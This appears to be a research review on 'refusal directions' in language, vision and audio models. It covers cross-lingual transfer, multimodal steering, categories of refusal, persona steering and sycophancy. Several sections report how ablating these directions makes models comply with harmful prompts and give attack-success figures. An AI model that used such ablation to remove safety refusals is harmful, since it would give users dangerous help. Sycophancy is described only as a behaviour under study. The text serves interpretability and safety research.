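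Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in all the safety-aligned languages. English's dominance in the training of many models might have explained this, so Wang and colleagues also computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts in three models. Ablating any of these brought compliance close to or above 90% across the other safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. Adding a direction reduced compliance. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English direction reduced it to 0% for most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

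Refusals in these models typically began with "Ich" in German and often with an apology in Japanese, so a direction that stops all of them can't just be a push towards the English word "I". Training on English refusals might still have created the direction. Labunets argued that training on refusals with the same first word could create a single dominant direction.

Wang and colleagues found that the directions for different languages were nearly parallel, which would explain the transfer. They attribute the weaker refusals outside English to less distinct clusters of harmful and harmless prompts. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the other. In Llama, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. Separation by this measure can't be the whole explanation, because Llama refused nearly everything in German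 but very little in Yoruba.

The English–Chinese transfer in LLaDA-8B fits the same pattern, but in Llama and Qwen, a direction computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to other languages. It transferred better in Gemma, which refused more often in Yoruba.

### When high compliance proves little

Yoruba was the only language in that comparison with both few resources and weak refusals. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Farsi). The experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

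Ablating the Bashkir direction lowered the model's compliance with harmful prompts in Tajik from 92.0% to 84.6%, so the high final figure is not evidence that the direction transferred. Before ablation, the model already complied with 87.9% of harmful prompts in Bashkir. When a model refuses so few prompts to begin with, almost any intervention that leaves it working will end with high compliance.

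A simple difference doesn't solve the problem, because a rise from 88% to 98% is only 10 points but removes most of the remaining refusals. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the largest increase that was possible:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Δ is 1 if ablation removes every remaining refusal, 0 if it changes nothing and negative if the model refuses more often. Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, so Δ = 9.8/12.1 = 0.81. The table gives compliance after ablation, with Δ in brackets.

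| Direction from | English prompts (4.9% before) | Belarusian (24.7% before) | Bashkir (87.9% before) | Tajik (92.0% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

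The correction changes the results for Bashkir and Tajik prompts. The English direction removed most of the few refusals that remained after it. The Bashkir and Tajik directions removed almost none or made the model refuse more, even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that languages with very weak refusals do not yield a direction that reliably affects refusal anywhere.

That claim is about right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik. The Tajik refusal direction is weak, but ablating it raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. That is a Δ of 0.63, larger than the 0.56 for the Belarusian direction on Tajik prompts, which Ivanova counts as successful transfer. Ablating the Tajik direction also raised compliance in English from about 5% to 33%.

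The normalised effect, Δ, is sensitive to small changes when the model originally refused few prompts. It refused only 8% of the Tajik prompts, or about 46 if the test set was the same size as Wang and colleagues'. In that case, twelve answers switching between refusal and compliance would shift Δ by about 0.26. Negative values can also make an effect look larger than it is, because Δ can't rise above 1 but can fall well below −1. The −1.30 for Bashkir corresponds to a drop in compliance of less than 16 percentage points.

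When a model rarely refuses in a language, adding a refusal direction is a better test than removing one, because compliance is already high and can't rise much further. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in both languages, though less reliably than in Belarusian, where compliance fell from 24% to 1%. Ivanova reports this test only for the English direction, so it is unclear whether the Bashkir and Tajik directions could cause refusals.

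### Why a language might yield a weak direction

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) offers a possible explanation from a study of 18 languages in three models. In several languages with limited training data, such as Hindi and Swahili, a classifier could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones by their activations. But the activations for harmful prompts often did not lie far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu this distinction was weaker, and in late layers the classifier did little better than chance.

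The two-number model shows how this could produce Ivanova's uneven results. Suppose the model refuses a prompt when its projection score on the English direction, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), exceeds 3.9. English harmful prompts average (4, 5) and score 6.4, so the model refuses them. In a weaker language, harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The first number separates the two groups easily, but the harmful prompts score only 3.2, so the model complies.

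The difference in means for the weaker language is (3, 0), which points along (1, 0). Ablating that direction from the English harmful average leaves (0, 5), which scores 4.0, so the model still refuses. Ablating the English direction reduces the score to zero in both languages. Adding the English vector (3, 4) to (4, 1) gives (7, 5), which scores 8.2, so the model refuses in the weaker language. Only the English direction works in both languages, although the model has just one mechanism for refusing.

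Part of the asymmetry may also come from the search. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. A search that allowed for these differences might find a stronger direction in either language, just as a different layer gave a much stronger one in Llama-3.1-8B.

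The translations are another source of doubt. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages the prompts were translated into, checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. If the model misunderstood some of the harmful prompts, it would have been less likely to refuse them, and their average activation would reveal less about refusal. WildGuard also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if the answer is confused. Even in Belarusian, where the model complied with 24% of prompts before ablation, only 16% of its answers counted as successful attacks.

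## Text-derived directions tested on images and video

Images and speech are a harder test than other languages of whether a direction found on text carries over within the same model. English and Yoruba prompts reach the model as tokens from a shared text vocabulary, which images and speech do not use.

Most researchers who have run this test added a direction to make the model refuse more. Only a few removed one, which is necessary to show that refusals of images or speech depend on the direction.

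### How an image reaches the language model

In a vision-language model, the encoder divides an image into small patches, and the projection module converts the encoder's output into visual tokens, which sit next to the text tokens in the input sequence. A blank white 1024 × 768 pixel image takes up about 770 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 3,120 in Pixtral-12B, so a one-line request may be a tiny part of the input.

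Developers mostly use text to train the language model to refuse. D'Incà and colleagues point out that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from this language model, with little safety training on images. Text training could still cover images if a photo of a bomb and a written description of one produced similar activations in the layers that control refusal. It would fail if visual tokens put the model into states that did not occur during its safety training.

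Models refuse much less when the harmful content is in the image. D'Incà and colleagues tested five models on HADES, a collection of about 4,500 harmful images with written requests. The models refused 77% to 97% of the time when the text was openly harmful, but 17% to 65% of the time when a neutral request replaced it and only the image revealed the harm. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that nine of ten models refused less than 26% of the time when harmful images came with harmless questions. With a neutral question, models refused images of harmful text more often (61% to 100%) than harmful photographs (10% to 93%). Safety training on text therefore seems to apply more reliably to words in a picture than to what the picture shows.

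### What a blank image changes

The same ten-model comparison concludes that refusal depends mainly on the text, not the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, call this incorrect. They attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

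They separated a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart from its general readiness to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests it refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then

separation = z(H) − z(F), and threshold = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A lower threshold means the model refuses more readily. Without an image, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of harmful requests and 20.9% of harmless ones. The z values are 0.30 and −0.81, which gives a separation of 1.11 and a threshold of about 0.25. With the blank image, it refused 29.3% of harmful requests and 4.8% of harmless ones. The separation was almost unchanged at 1.12, but the threshold rose to about 1.10. The blank image made the model refuse both kinds of request less often, but its refusals separated harmful requests from harmless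 ones about as well as before.

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and more lenient in 7. The effect differed between models. Qwen3-VL-2B went from refusing 40.0% of the harmless requests to 74.1%. Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image, but filler text of the same length mostly did not.

The two studies disagree less than it seems. Half the models in the earlier comparison refused over 90% of directly harmful requests in every condition, so an image could not raise their refusal rates much. A shift in the refusal threshold shows up most on borderline requests, like many of those Zhang and colleagues used.

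Zhang and colleagues also looked for this shift inside Qwen3-VL-8B by averaging the change that the blank image made to the activation at the last input token. Adding this average to 100 harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from the same requests with the image attached lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. The average shift therefore accounts for about half of the image's effect on refusals in this model.

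In three of the five models tested, the shift also appeared along a known refusal direction. In Kimi-VL and another version of LLaVA, refusals changed but the score along that direction did not, so correcting the score would probably not help those two models.

### Centring on coloured images

D'Incà and colleagues designed their method, MARS, around a shift of this kind. They took the refusal direction entirely from text, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. They kept only the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. In their first attempt, they amplified whatever was already present along the direction:

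x′ = x + α(r̂·x)r̂

Steering with α = 1 doubles the projection score. This should strengthen refusal of harmful inputs and leave harmless ones alone, as long as the harmless ones score near or below zero. Safe images did not meet this condition, and at one layer of Gemma 3 the steering made the model refuse 96.4% of them.

Suppose a safe image scores 6, an unsafe one scores 8, and the model refuses above 5. Doubling the scores to 12 and 16 pushes both images further into refusal. Suppose also that images of random colours, which show nothing, score 6.5 on average. That 6.5 must come from having an image in the prompt. Subtracting it gives centred scores of −0.5 for the safe image and 1.5 for the unsafe one. MARS steers only when the centred score is positive, so it does not steer for the safe image.

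The gap between the two scores is 2 both before and after the subtraction. Centring therefore moves zero to a more useful place, much as the affine edit does for text, but it doesn't make the direction any better at ranking images by harm, and an AUROC computed from the scores would not change. D'Incà and colleagues report better separation after centring, but they measured it with cosine similarity, which divides each score by the length of the activation. If both activations had length 20 before centring and length 5 after, the cosines would change from 0.3 and 0.4 to −0.1 and 0.3. The gap between the cosines would quadruple, even though the scores would still be 2 apart.

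MARS steers at one layer, which it selects using only text. It favours layers where a second set of prompts gives a similar direction and where harmful and harmless prompts are clearly separated. The steering strength is the distance from the activation to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused prompts and one for answered prompts, regardless of how far the score is above zero. A safe image that scored 0.1 after centring could therefore be steered as strongly as an unsafe one that scored 1.5, which may explain some of the remaining over-refusal.

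In the main test, the models described images from ViSU, a collection of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The last column shows results for harmful videos paired with harmless-sounding requests, taken from the benchmark Video-SafetyBench. Arrows show refusal rates before and after steering.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused with MARS | Safe images refused without centring | Harmful videos refused |
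|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% | – |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 7.3% | 99.2% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 10.3% | 63.9% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

Directions computed from a couple of hundred written instructions made every model refuse more unsafe images and three of the four video models refuse most harmful videos. On HADES with the neutral request, MARS raised refusals to 59% in Gemma 3 and to between 88% and 99.5% in the other four models. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, refusals rose by 32 percentage points on HADES and 28 on ViSU, even though the model refused so few harmful instructions that only 33 were left for computing the direction.

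Centring mattered most for Molmo2, which refused nearly every safe image without it. But it also lowered Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on unsafe images from 97.9% to 78.5%. Centring moves the zero point upwards, so the models refuse fewer safe images, but some unsafe ones then fall below it too.

A second group of researchers reports a similar result in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). They computed directions from harmful text that Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B reliably refused, then added these directions while the models processed risky combinations of image and text that they had previously failed to refuse. Many of the directions substantially raised the models' tendency to refuse, and those from certain layers affected risky inputs more than harmless ones.

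### Where MARS falls short

On InternVL 3.5, MARS raised video refusals only from 4.7% to 11.9%. D'Incà and colleagues also tested SASA, an older defence that trains a classifier on the model's activations using multimodal safety data, and it refused 76.9% of the same videos. Some of SASA's higher rate may come from training on similar jailbreaks, but the most likely explanation is that InternVL's activations distinguish harmful videos and the text-derived direction misses most of the difference.

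The video results also do not measure over-refusal, because the benchmark's videos are all harmful. A method that refused every video would score 100%. This is a real possibility, since Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images without centring, although MARS itself refused far fewer.

MARS lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, from 50.8% to 38.2%, while the other four models kept their accuracy. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to modest over-refusal. Yet Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of the safe ViSU images, so a researcher who checked only those would have expected almost no harm. Diagrams and exam questions may produce quite different scores from everyday photos.

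The researchers counted refusals with a phrase list, which adds some uncertainty to all of these figures. A description that included "I cannot identify this person" would count as a refusal. The list may also have counted harmful responses as refusals. With MARS, 88.3% of InternVL's responses on HADES counted as refusals, but Llama Guard rated only 79.8% safe, so at least 8% contained a refusal phrase and were still rated unsafe. Llama Guard reads only text and makes mistakes of its own, so it isn't clear which classifier was wrong.

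### Steering inside the image encoder

MARS acts on the language model. Text never passes through the image encoder, so steering the encoder requires a direction computed from images. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) computed such directions for Qwen3-VL-4B in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*. At several encoder layers, they took the difference in means between 100 safe and 100 unsafe images, then strengthened or reversed each visual token's component along that direction.

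Steering in the early layers could raise refusals of unsafe images from 84% to 96% or cut them to 6%. In later layers, the direction clearly separated safe from unsafe images, but refusals of unsafe images stayed between 80% and 84% regardless of steering strength. Bosco and Srinivasan similarly found that a direction in text models detected harm well but did not control refusal.

The results in the early layers look more like damage to the image than control over refusal. A moderate push raised refusals of unsafe images to 94%, but a stronger push the same way cut them to 6%. If the direction represented harm, the stronger push should not have reduced refusals. Refusals of safe images also changed, to 88% at the strictest setting and 8% at the most lenient. When Karamat and colleagues shrank all the activations in those layers by 15%, without using any direction, the model refused every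 unsafe image and every photo in a set of ordinary captioned photos.

They report no comparison with random directions, though one would help to settle the question. They checked general ability with MMLU, which contains no images and so can't reveal damage to the encoder. At the highest strength, steering the later layers still raised refusals of safe images from 32% to 66%. In a second model, InternVL2.5-4B, they found a broadly similar pattern of separation across layers but did not try steering.

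### Refusals that are not about harm

Models may also refuse questions about images for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a user asks what a person in a photo did the day before. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied such questions in two InternVL3 models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on questions the model answered from the average on questions it refused. Both sets contained only questions whose answers were not in the image, so the direction reflects whether the model refused and gives little information about whether it noticed that evidence was missing.

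They tested the direction on 900 new questions under seven versions of the prompt. Adding it raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by between 1.1 and 15.1 percentage points. Random directions, and directions computed after shuffling the labels, had no such effect in the two prompt versions where the researchers tried them. The procedure therefore works for this behaviour too, but weakly:

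| Model | Refused by default | Added by steering | Added by a written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 8.0 points | 27.0 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 4.4 points | 38.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 5.2 points | 30.3 points |

A written instruction told the model to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. Fine-tuning on example answers had an even larger effect, raising refusals to between 88% and 95%. After fine-tuning, however, 31% of one model's responses mixed a refusal with an attempt to answer.

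When steering turned answers into refusals, 43% to 82% of those refusals gave missing evidence as the reason, and many of the rest gave no clear reason. The steered models refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, and their accuracy on MMMU barely changed. However, describing an image is an easy test, and specific questions that the same images can answer would be a harder one. Suresh and colleagues also did not test whether a direction for harmful requests would have worked on the questions that the steered models refused.

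In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted operators to be able to configure what a model refuses, for example by having it answer only questions about biology. They used four older vision-language models with weak safety training. Instructions alone hardly made these models refuse, so there were few natural refusals from which to compute a direction. The researchers therefore appended a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry," to each out-of-scope question and subtracted the activations for the question alone from the activations with the refusal.

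That vector can make a model refuse, but it doesn't specify when. A small network learns to move out-of-scope questions along the vector and leave in-scope questions where they are. In human ratings, the models refused 80% to 99.5% of out-of-scope questions and at most 10.5% of in-scope ones. When the researchers dropped a training term that keeps the changes for the two groups perpendicular, LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 80% to 100% of in-scope questions. The experiment shows that researchers can attach refusal to almost any condition they can train a network to recognise, but it is not evidence that these models already had a direction for "off topic".

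### Strengthening refusal of spoken requests

Audio models have a similar design, in which a speech encoder and a projection module feed an ordinary language model. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) converted harmful and harmless written questions into synthetic speech and tried to make Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio refuse the harmful ones. Directions computed by comparing spoken inputs made things worse. They conclude that speech activations are unsuitable for this kind of steering.

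One of their two results doesn't support that conclusion. The vector they added was

v = mean(harmless speech) − mean(harmful speech)

This is the usual refusal direction with its sign reversed, so adding it should reduce refusals. Harmful answers rose from 51.6% to 84.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 72.4% in Kimi-Audio, as expected if the direction found on speech controls refusal. The researchers' other vector ran from harmful questions that the model answered to harmful questions that it refused. Adding it should have increased refusals, but harmful answers rose to 90.8% in Qwen2-Audio and 30.7% in Kimi-Audio. This second vector failed, although it was built from only 100 harmful questions divided between the two groups.

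Lin and colleagues' own method leaves the speech unchanged and appends "I cannot assist with that" to the written part of the prompt. They average the resulting change in activations, remove the parts that vary most among harmless spoken questions, and use the result as the steering vector. This cut harmful answers to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and 10.0% in Kimi-Audio. The average of the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless ones answered rose from 70% to 80% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61% to 89% in Kimi-Audio. The method therefore improved safety without increasing over-refusal, at least on these questions.

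### Removing a direction

Very few researchers have tried to remove a refusal direction while a model processes anything other than text. Two studies from autumn 2026 did so with images or speech, but no one appears to have tried it with video.

Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, computed directions from harmful and harmless text and removed them from the language model inside several multimodal models. The models then gave harmful answers more often to harmful text paired with HADES images and to harmful requests in synthetic speech. Removing random directions of the same size did not have this effect. The researchers also computed directions from the images or audio themselves and removed them at the encoder, the projection module and the layers that merge the two kinds of input, but none of these removals raised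 the rate of harmful answers.

This shows that a text direction still matters when an image is present, but not that it controls refusals caused by an image, because the text was harmful too. When Han and colleagues swapped in a harmless image and kept the harmful text, the attack still worked, so its success depended on the text. On VLGuard, another collection of unsafe image-and-text prompts, the attack raised harmful answers modestly, from 3% to 15%. The missing experiment would take images that a model refuses to discuss when asked a neutral question, remove the text direction, and count how many refusals remain.

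Han and colleagues found no effect at the encoder, which is hard to reconcile with the large swings that Karamat and colleagues saw there. The two teams used different models, but Han and colleagues also compared each result with a random direction and discarded runs in which the model's output collapsed. These checks make it more likely that at least some of the earlier swings came from disruption to the model.

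Han and colleagues also report that a direction from a base chat model worked without any map in models derived from it, when the activations had the same length. This is less surprising than transfer between unrelated models, because a derived model starts from the base model's weights.

For speech there is a more direct comparison between text and audio directions. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured how strongly a model leans towards refusal when it picks the first token of its answer:

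G = log(total probability of refusal openers) − log(total probability of compliance openers)

G is the natural log of the ratio between the probability of refusal openers, such as "I" and "Sorry", and that of compliance openers, such as "Sure" and "Here". On harmful spoken requests, Qwen2.5-Omni had an average G of 6.85, which corresponds to refusal openers being about 940 times as likely. Removing a speech-derived direction at one middle layer of the language model lowered G to −0.25, where compliance is slightly more likely. Removing the equivalent direction at the projection module changed G by only 0.013.

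The researchers then gave the model spoken prompts and removed a direction computed from the written versions. This had 99% of the effect of removing the speech-derived direction. In the reverse test, removing the speech-derived direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text-derived one on written prompts. This is the best evidence so far that refusal of non-text inputs depends on a direction that researchers can find using text alone.

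The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and from synthetic voices reading the prompts word for word. The model may convert such speech into something close to text and then refuse it as it would a written prompt. It can't do this with photographs, so the result may not carry over to them. Part of the effect may also reflect wording, because only the harmless prompts came from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the speech direction using naturally worded harmless prompts, removing it lowered G by 1.79 instead of 7.10.

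A change in the first token also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Removing speech-derived directions lowered G by roughly similar amounts in four models, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers was 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and zero in DeSTA. Ultravox and DeSTA started with higher values of G, so they may still have leaned towards refusal afterwards. Foo and Lee also removed the direction at only one layer. Removing it throughout the network, as Arditi and colleagues did, might have had more effect on those two models' answers.

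## Other kinds of refusal and other behaviours

Chat models sometimes decline requests that have nothing to do with harm, and many of these refusals persist when researchers ablate the direction for safety refusals. Researchers have also applied the method to behaviours other than refusal, such as flattering the user, with mixed results.

### Eleven categories of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used 11 sets of prompts. Six concerned harmful or sensitive content, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that a chatbot is not qualified to give. Four concerned requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as human. The last came from XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound similar. For each set, Joad and colleagues took the difference in means between 32 prompts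 that a model should decline and 32 ordinary ones, using versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

In Gemma, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest value was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between XSTest and incomplete requests. Small samples don't explain these differences, since directions from different samples of one category had a similarity above 0.95. Topic alone probably doesn't explain them either, because every category covered many topics.

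A cosine similarity of 0.5 between two refusal directions can arise simply because both are measured from the same pool of ordinary prompts, which ten of the sets shared. Suppose the averages for harmful, incomplete and ordinary prompts were all equally far apart. They would form an equilateral triangle, and the two refusal directions would be the sides that meet at the ordinary average, 60 degrees apart, which gives a similarity of exactly 0.5. The similarity therefore doesn't show whether these refusals share anything, and interventions are a better test.

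### Why adding and removing disagree

Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. They used 100 prompts that the model should decline and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering along any of the directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and 93% of the harmless ones. Steering that strong makes a model refuse almost everything, so any differences between the directions would be hard to see.

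The directions did differ at an intermediate strength. The direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse all the harmless prompts, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47% of them. But directions that caused similar over-refusal also caused similar refusal of the other prompts. They differed mainly in how much steering they needed to cause the same amount of refusal.

The directions also affected the reason the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it couldn't understand the question. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals in a 25-prompt test cited its own limitations. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the same direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

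Ablating a direction gave different results. The table shows how many prompts each model still refused after Joad and colleagues ablated a single direction for safety refusals.

| Category | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
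| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |

Each category had 47 prompts, all of which Gemma had refused before ablation, so its baseline was 100%. The other models received the same prompts whether or not they had originally refused them, so their figures have no baseline. In Gemma, removing the safety direction stopped more than half of the refusals unrelated to safety but left a substantial share.

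The two-number model shows how adding and removing a refusal direction can give such different results. Suppose the first number tracks harm, the second tracks missing information, and the model refuses whenever their sum exceeds 4. Ordinary prompts average (1, 1), harmful ones (6, 1) and incomplete ones (1, 6). The two refusal directions, (5, 0) and (0, 5), are perpendicular. Adding either to the ordinary average gives a total of 7, so the model refuses. Ablating the harm direction reduces a harmful prompt to (0, 1), which the model answers, but leaves an incomplete prompt at (0, 6), which it still refuses. Both kinds of refusal depend on the same final decision but are triggered by different inputs to it. In Gemma the directions overlap, which could explain why removing one also stopped many refusals of the other kind.

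Addition is also an easier test than ablation because researchers can keep increasing the strength. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the one that matters, adding five times as much of it has the same effect along the one that matters. Ablation can remove only what is already there, so ablating a poor direction will fail. In Gemma, for example, adding any of the 11 directions could push refusals above 90%, but removing them one at a time stopped between 0% and 14% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts.

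Much of that failure probably comes from the choice of prompts. A direction computed from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, but a direction computed from a differently filtered sample of the same dataset stopped 76%. Joad and colleagues also report that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models, which they take as evidence of a shared core. In their detailed results, however, those figures appear under other ways of choosing prompts, and the mixture stopped an average of only 35% to 46% of refusals.

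Their other evidence for a shared core comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. At each of three layers, nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists. This may overstate the overlap, because with so few features active at once, many of the 1,000 may hardly have separated the prompts, and the same inactive features could have filled the bottom of every list.

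### Refusing because of an instruction

A model may also refuse a harmless request because its instructions tell it to. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared this "refusal in general contexts" with safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested how many directions it takes to control each kind, using up to five at once. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if control improves as directions are added up to t, then levels off. They counted an answer as a success only if it changed in the intended way and was still coherent.

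One direction was enough to cause or stop safety refusals in both Llama and Qwen, and further directions added little. Even five directions were not enough to do the same for general refusal. Removing all five had little effect on Llama in any of four test settings, while in Qwen it changed refusals but made many answers incoherent. The directions for safety refusals also did little to stop refusals when a model was instructed to decline everything, much as Llama 2 kept refusing under its default system prompt.

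However, this doesn't show that general refusal needs more than five directions, because Wang and colleagues measured the safety and general directions at different points. They computed the safety directions at the end of the request, when the model was about to answer. They computed the general ones at the end of a finished refusal or helpful answer, when the model's activation may have reflected how the response ended more than the decision to refuse. A fairer comparison would use the end of the prompt for both, with and without the instruction to refuse.

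### A persona that suppresses refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, came close to that comparison while studying whether a model's persona, the character it adopts, affects its refusals. They computed a "compliant persona" direction at the end of the prompt by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to be evasive. They then added this direction while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B processed 313 harmful prompts.

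Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. In some runs, the researchers added the persona direction and then removed it, either immediately or a few layers later.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, removed two layers later | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
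| Persona added, removed four layers later | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

Most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers. Zhong and Li describe the "neither" group as mostly incoherent or off topic. The effect was smaller in Qwen, where the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether a refusal the model has already computed reaches its output. The near-complete recovery at the same layer is weak evidence for this, because removing a vector immediately after adding it undoes the steering. The recovery two layers later is more informative, because the vector could already have affected the layers in between. But they did not remove the persona direction from an unsteered model, so they have not shown that ordinary refusals depend on it.

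It is also doubtful that the direction represents a persona. Several of the "evasive" instructions told the model to refuse, and one of the "compliant" ones told it not to, so the contrast was largely between answering and refusing under instruction. This is relevant to the question Wang and colleagues raised, because in the same Llama model a single direction derived from instructions had a large effect on refusals of harmful requests. The two kinds of refusal may therefore be less separate than the ablation results suggest.

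Zhong and Li argue that the persona direction can't simply cancel the refusal direction, because the two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama. But cancellation also depends on how long the added vector is. Adding a vector 10 units long at that angle lowers the refusal score by 1.8, which might be enough to stop a refusal.

This is a practical problem for anyone who steers a model towards an apparently harmless trait. The steered models answered 50 ordinary questions coherently and refused none of them, so a developer who tested only those questions would not have noticed that the models had also stopped refusing most of the requests they used to refuse.

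### Steering without refusal

Researchers study other behaviours by changing only the contrast. For truthfulness they compare true and false statements, and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, they compare sycophantic and independent answers. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, compare responses to instructions to show a trait with responses to instructions to avoid it, usually averaging activations over the response.

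The early results were less reliable than those for refusal. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Every question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. They measured the model's preference as

m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. They then added different multiples of the steering vector and fitted a line to the average m. If m rose from −2 to 0 to 2 as the multiplier went from −1 to 0 to 1, the slope, which they call steerability, would be 2.

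The vector hardly changed some behaviours, and on several datasets it pushed the model's answers the wrong way for nearly half of the questions. This was partly because the vector often worked better when the target answer was labelled A rather than B, or the reverse, even though the researchers had balanced the labels. An average across all questions would have hidden these differences.

Steerability on the 40 datasets was similar across the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors that worked under one prompt also tended to work, though usually less well, when the researchers changed the system prompt or added text to the question. Tan and colleagues therefore attribute steerability mostly to the dataset rather than the model. They only added vectors, with positive or negative multipliers, so their results don't show what ablation would do.

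### Sycophancy

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) make the most direct comparison between refusal and another behaviour, sycophancy, using Qwen2.5-7B. For sycophancy, they instructed the model to be sycophantic, computed one direction from the prompt and another from the response, then steered against them on 300 new questions. Steering against the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap between the model's sycophantic and normal behaviour, compared with 21.0% for the response direction and 74.9% for the two together.

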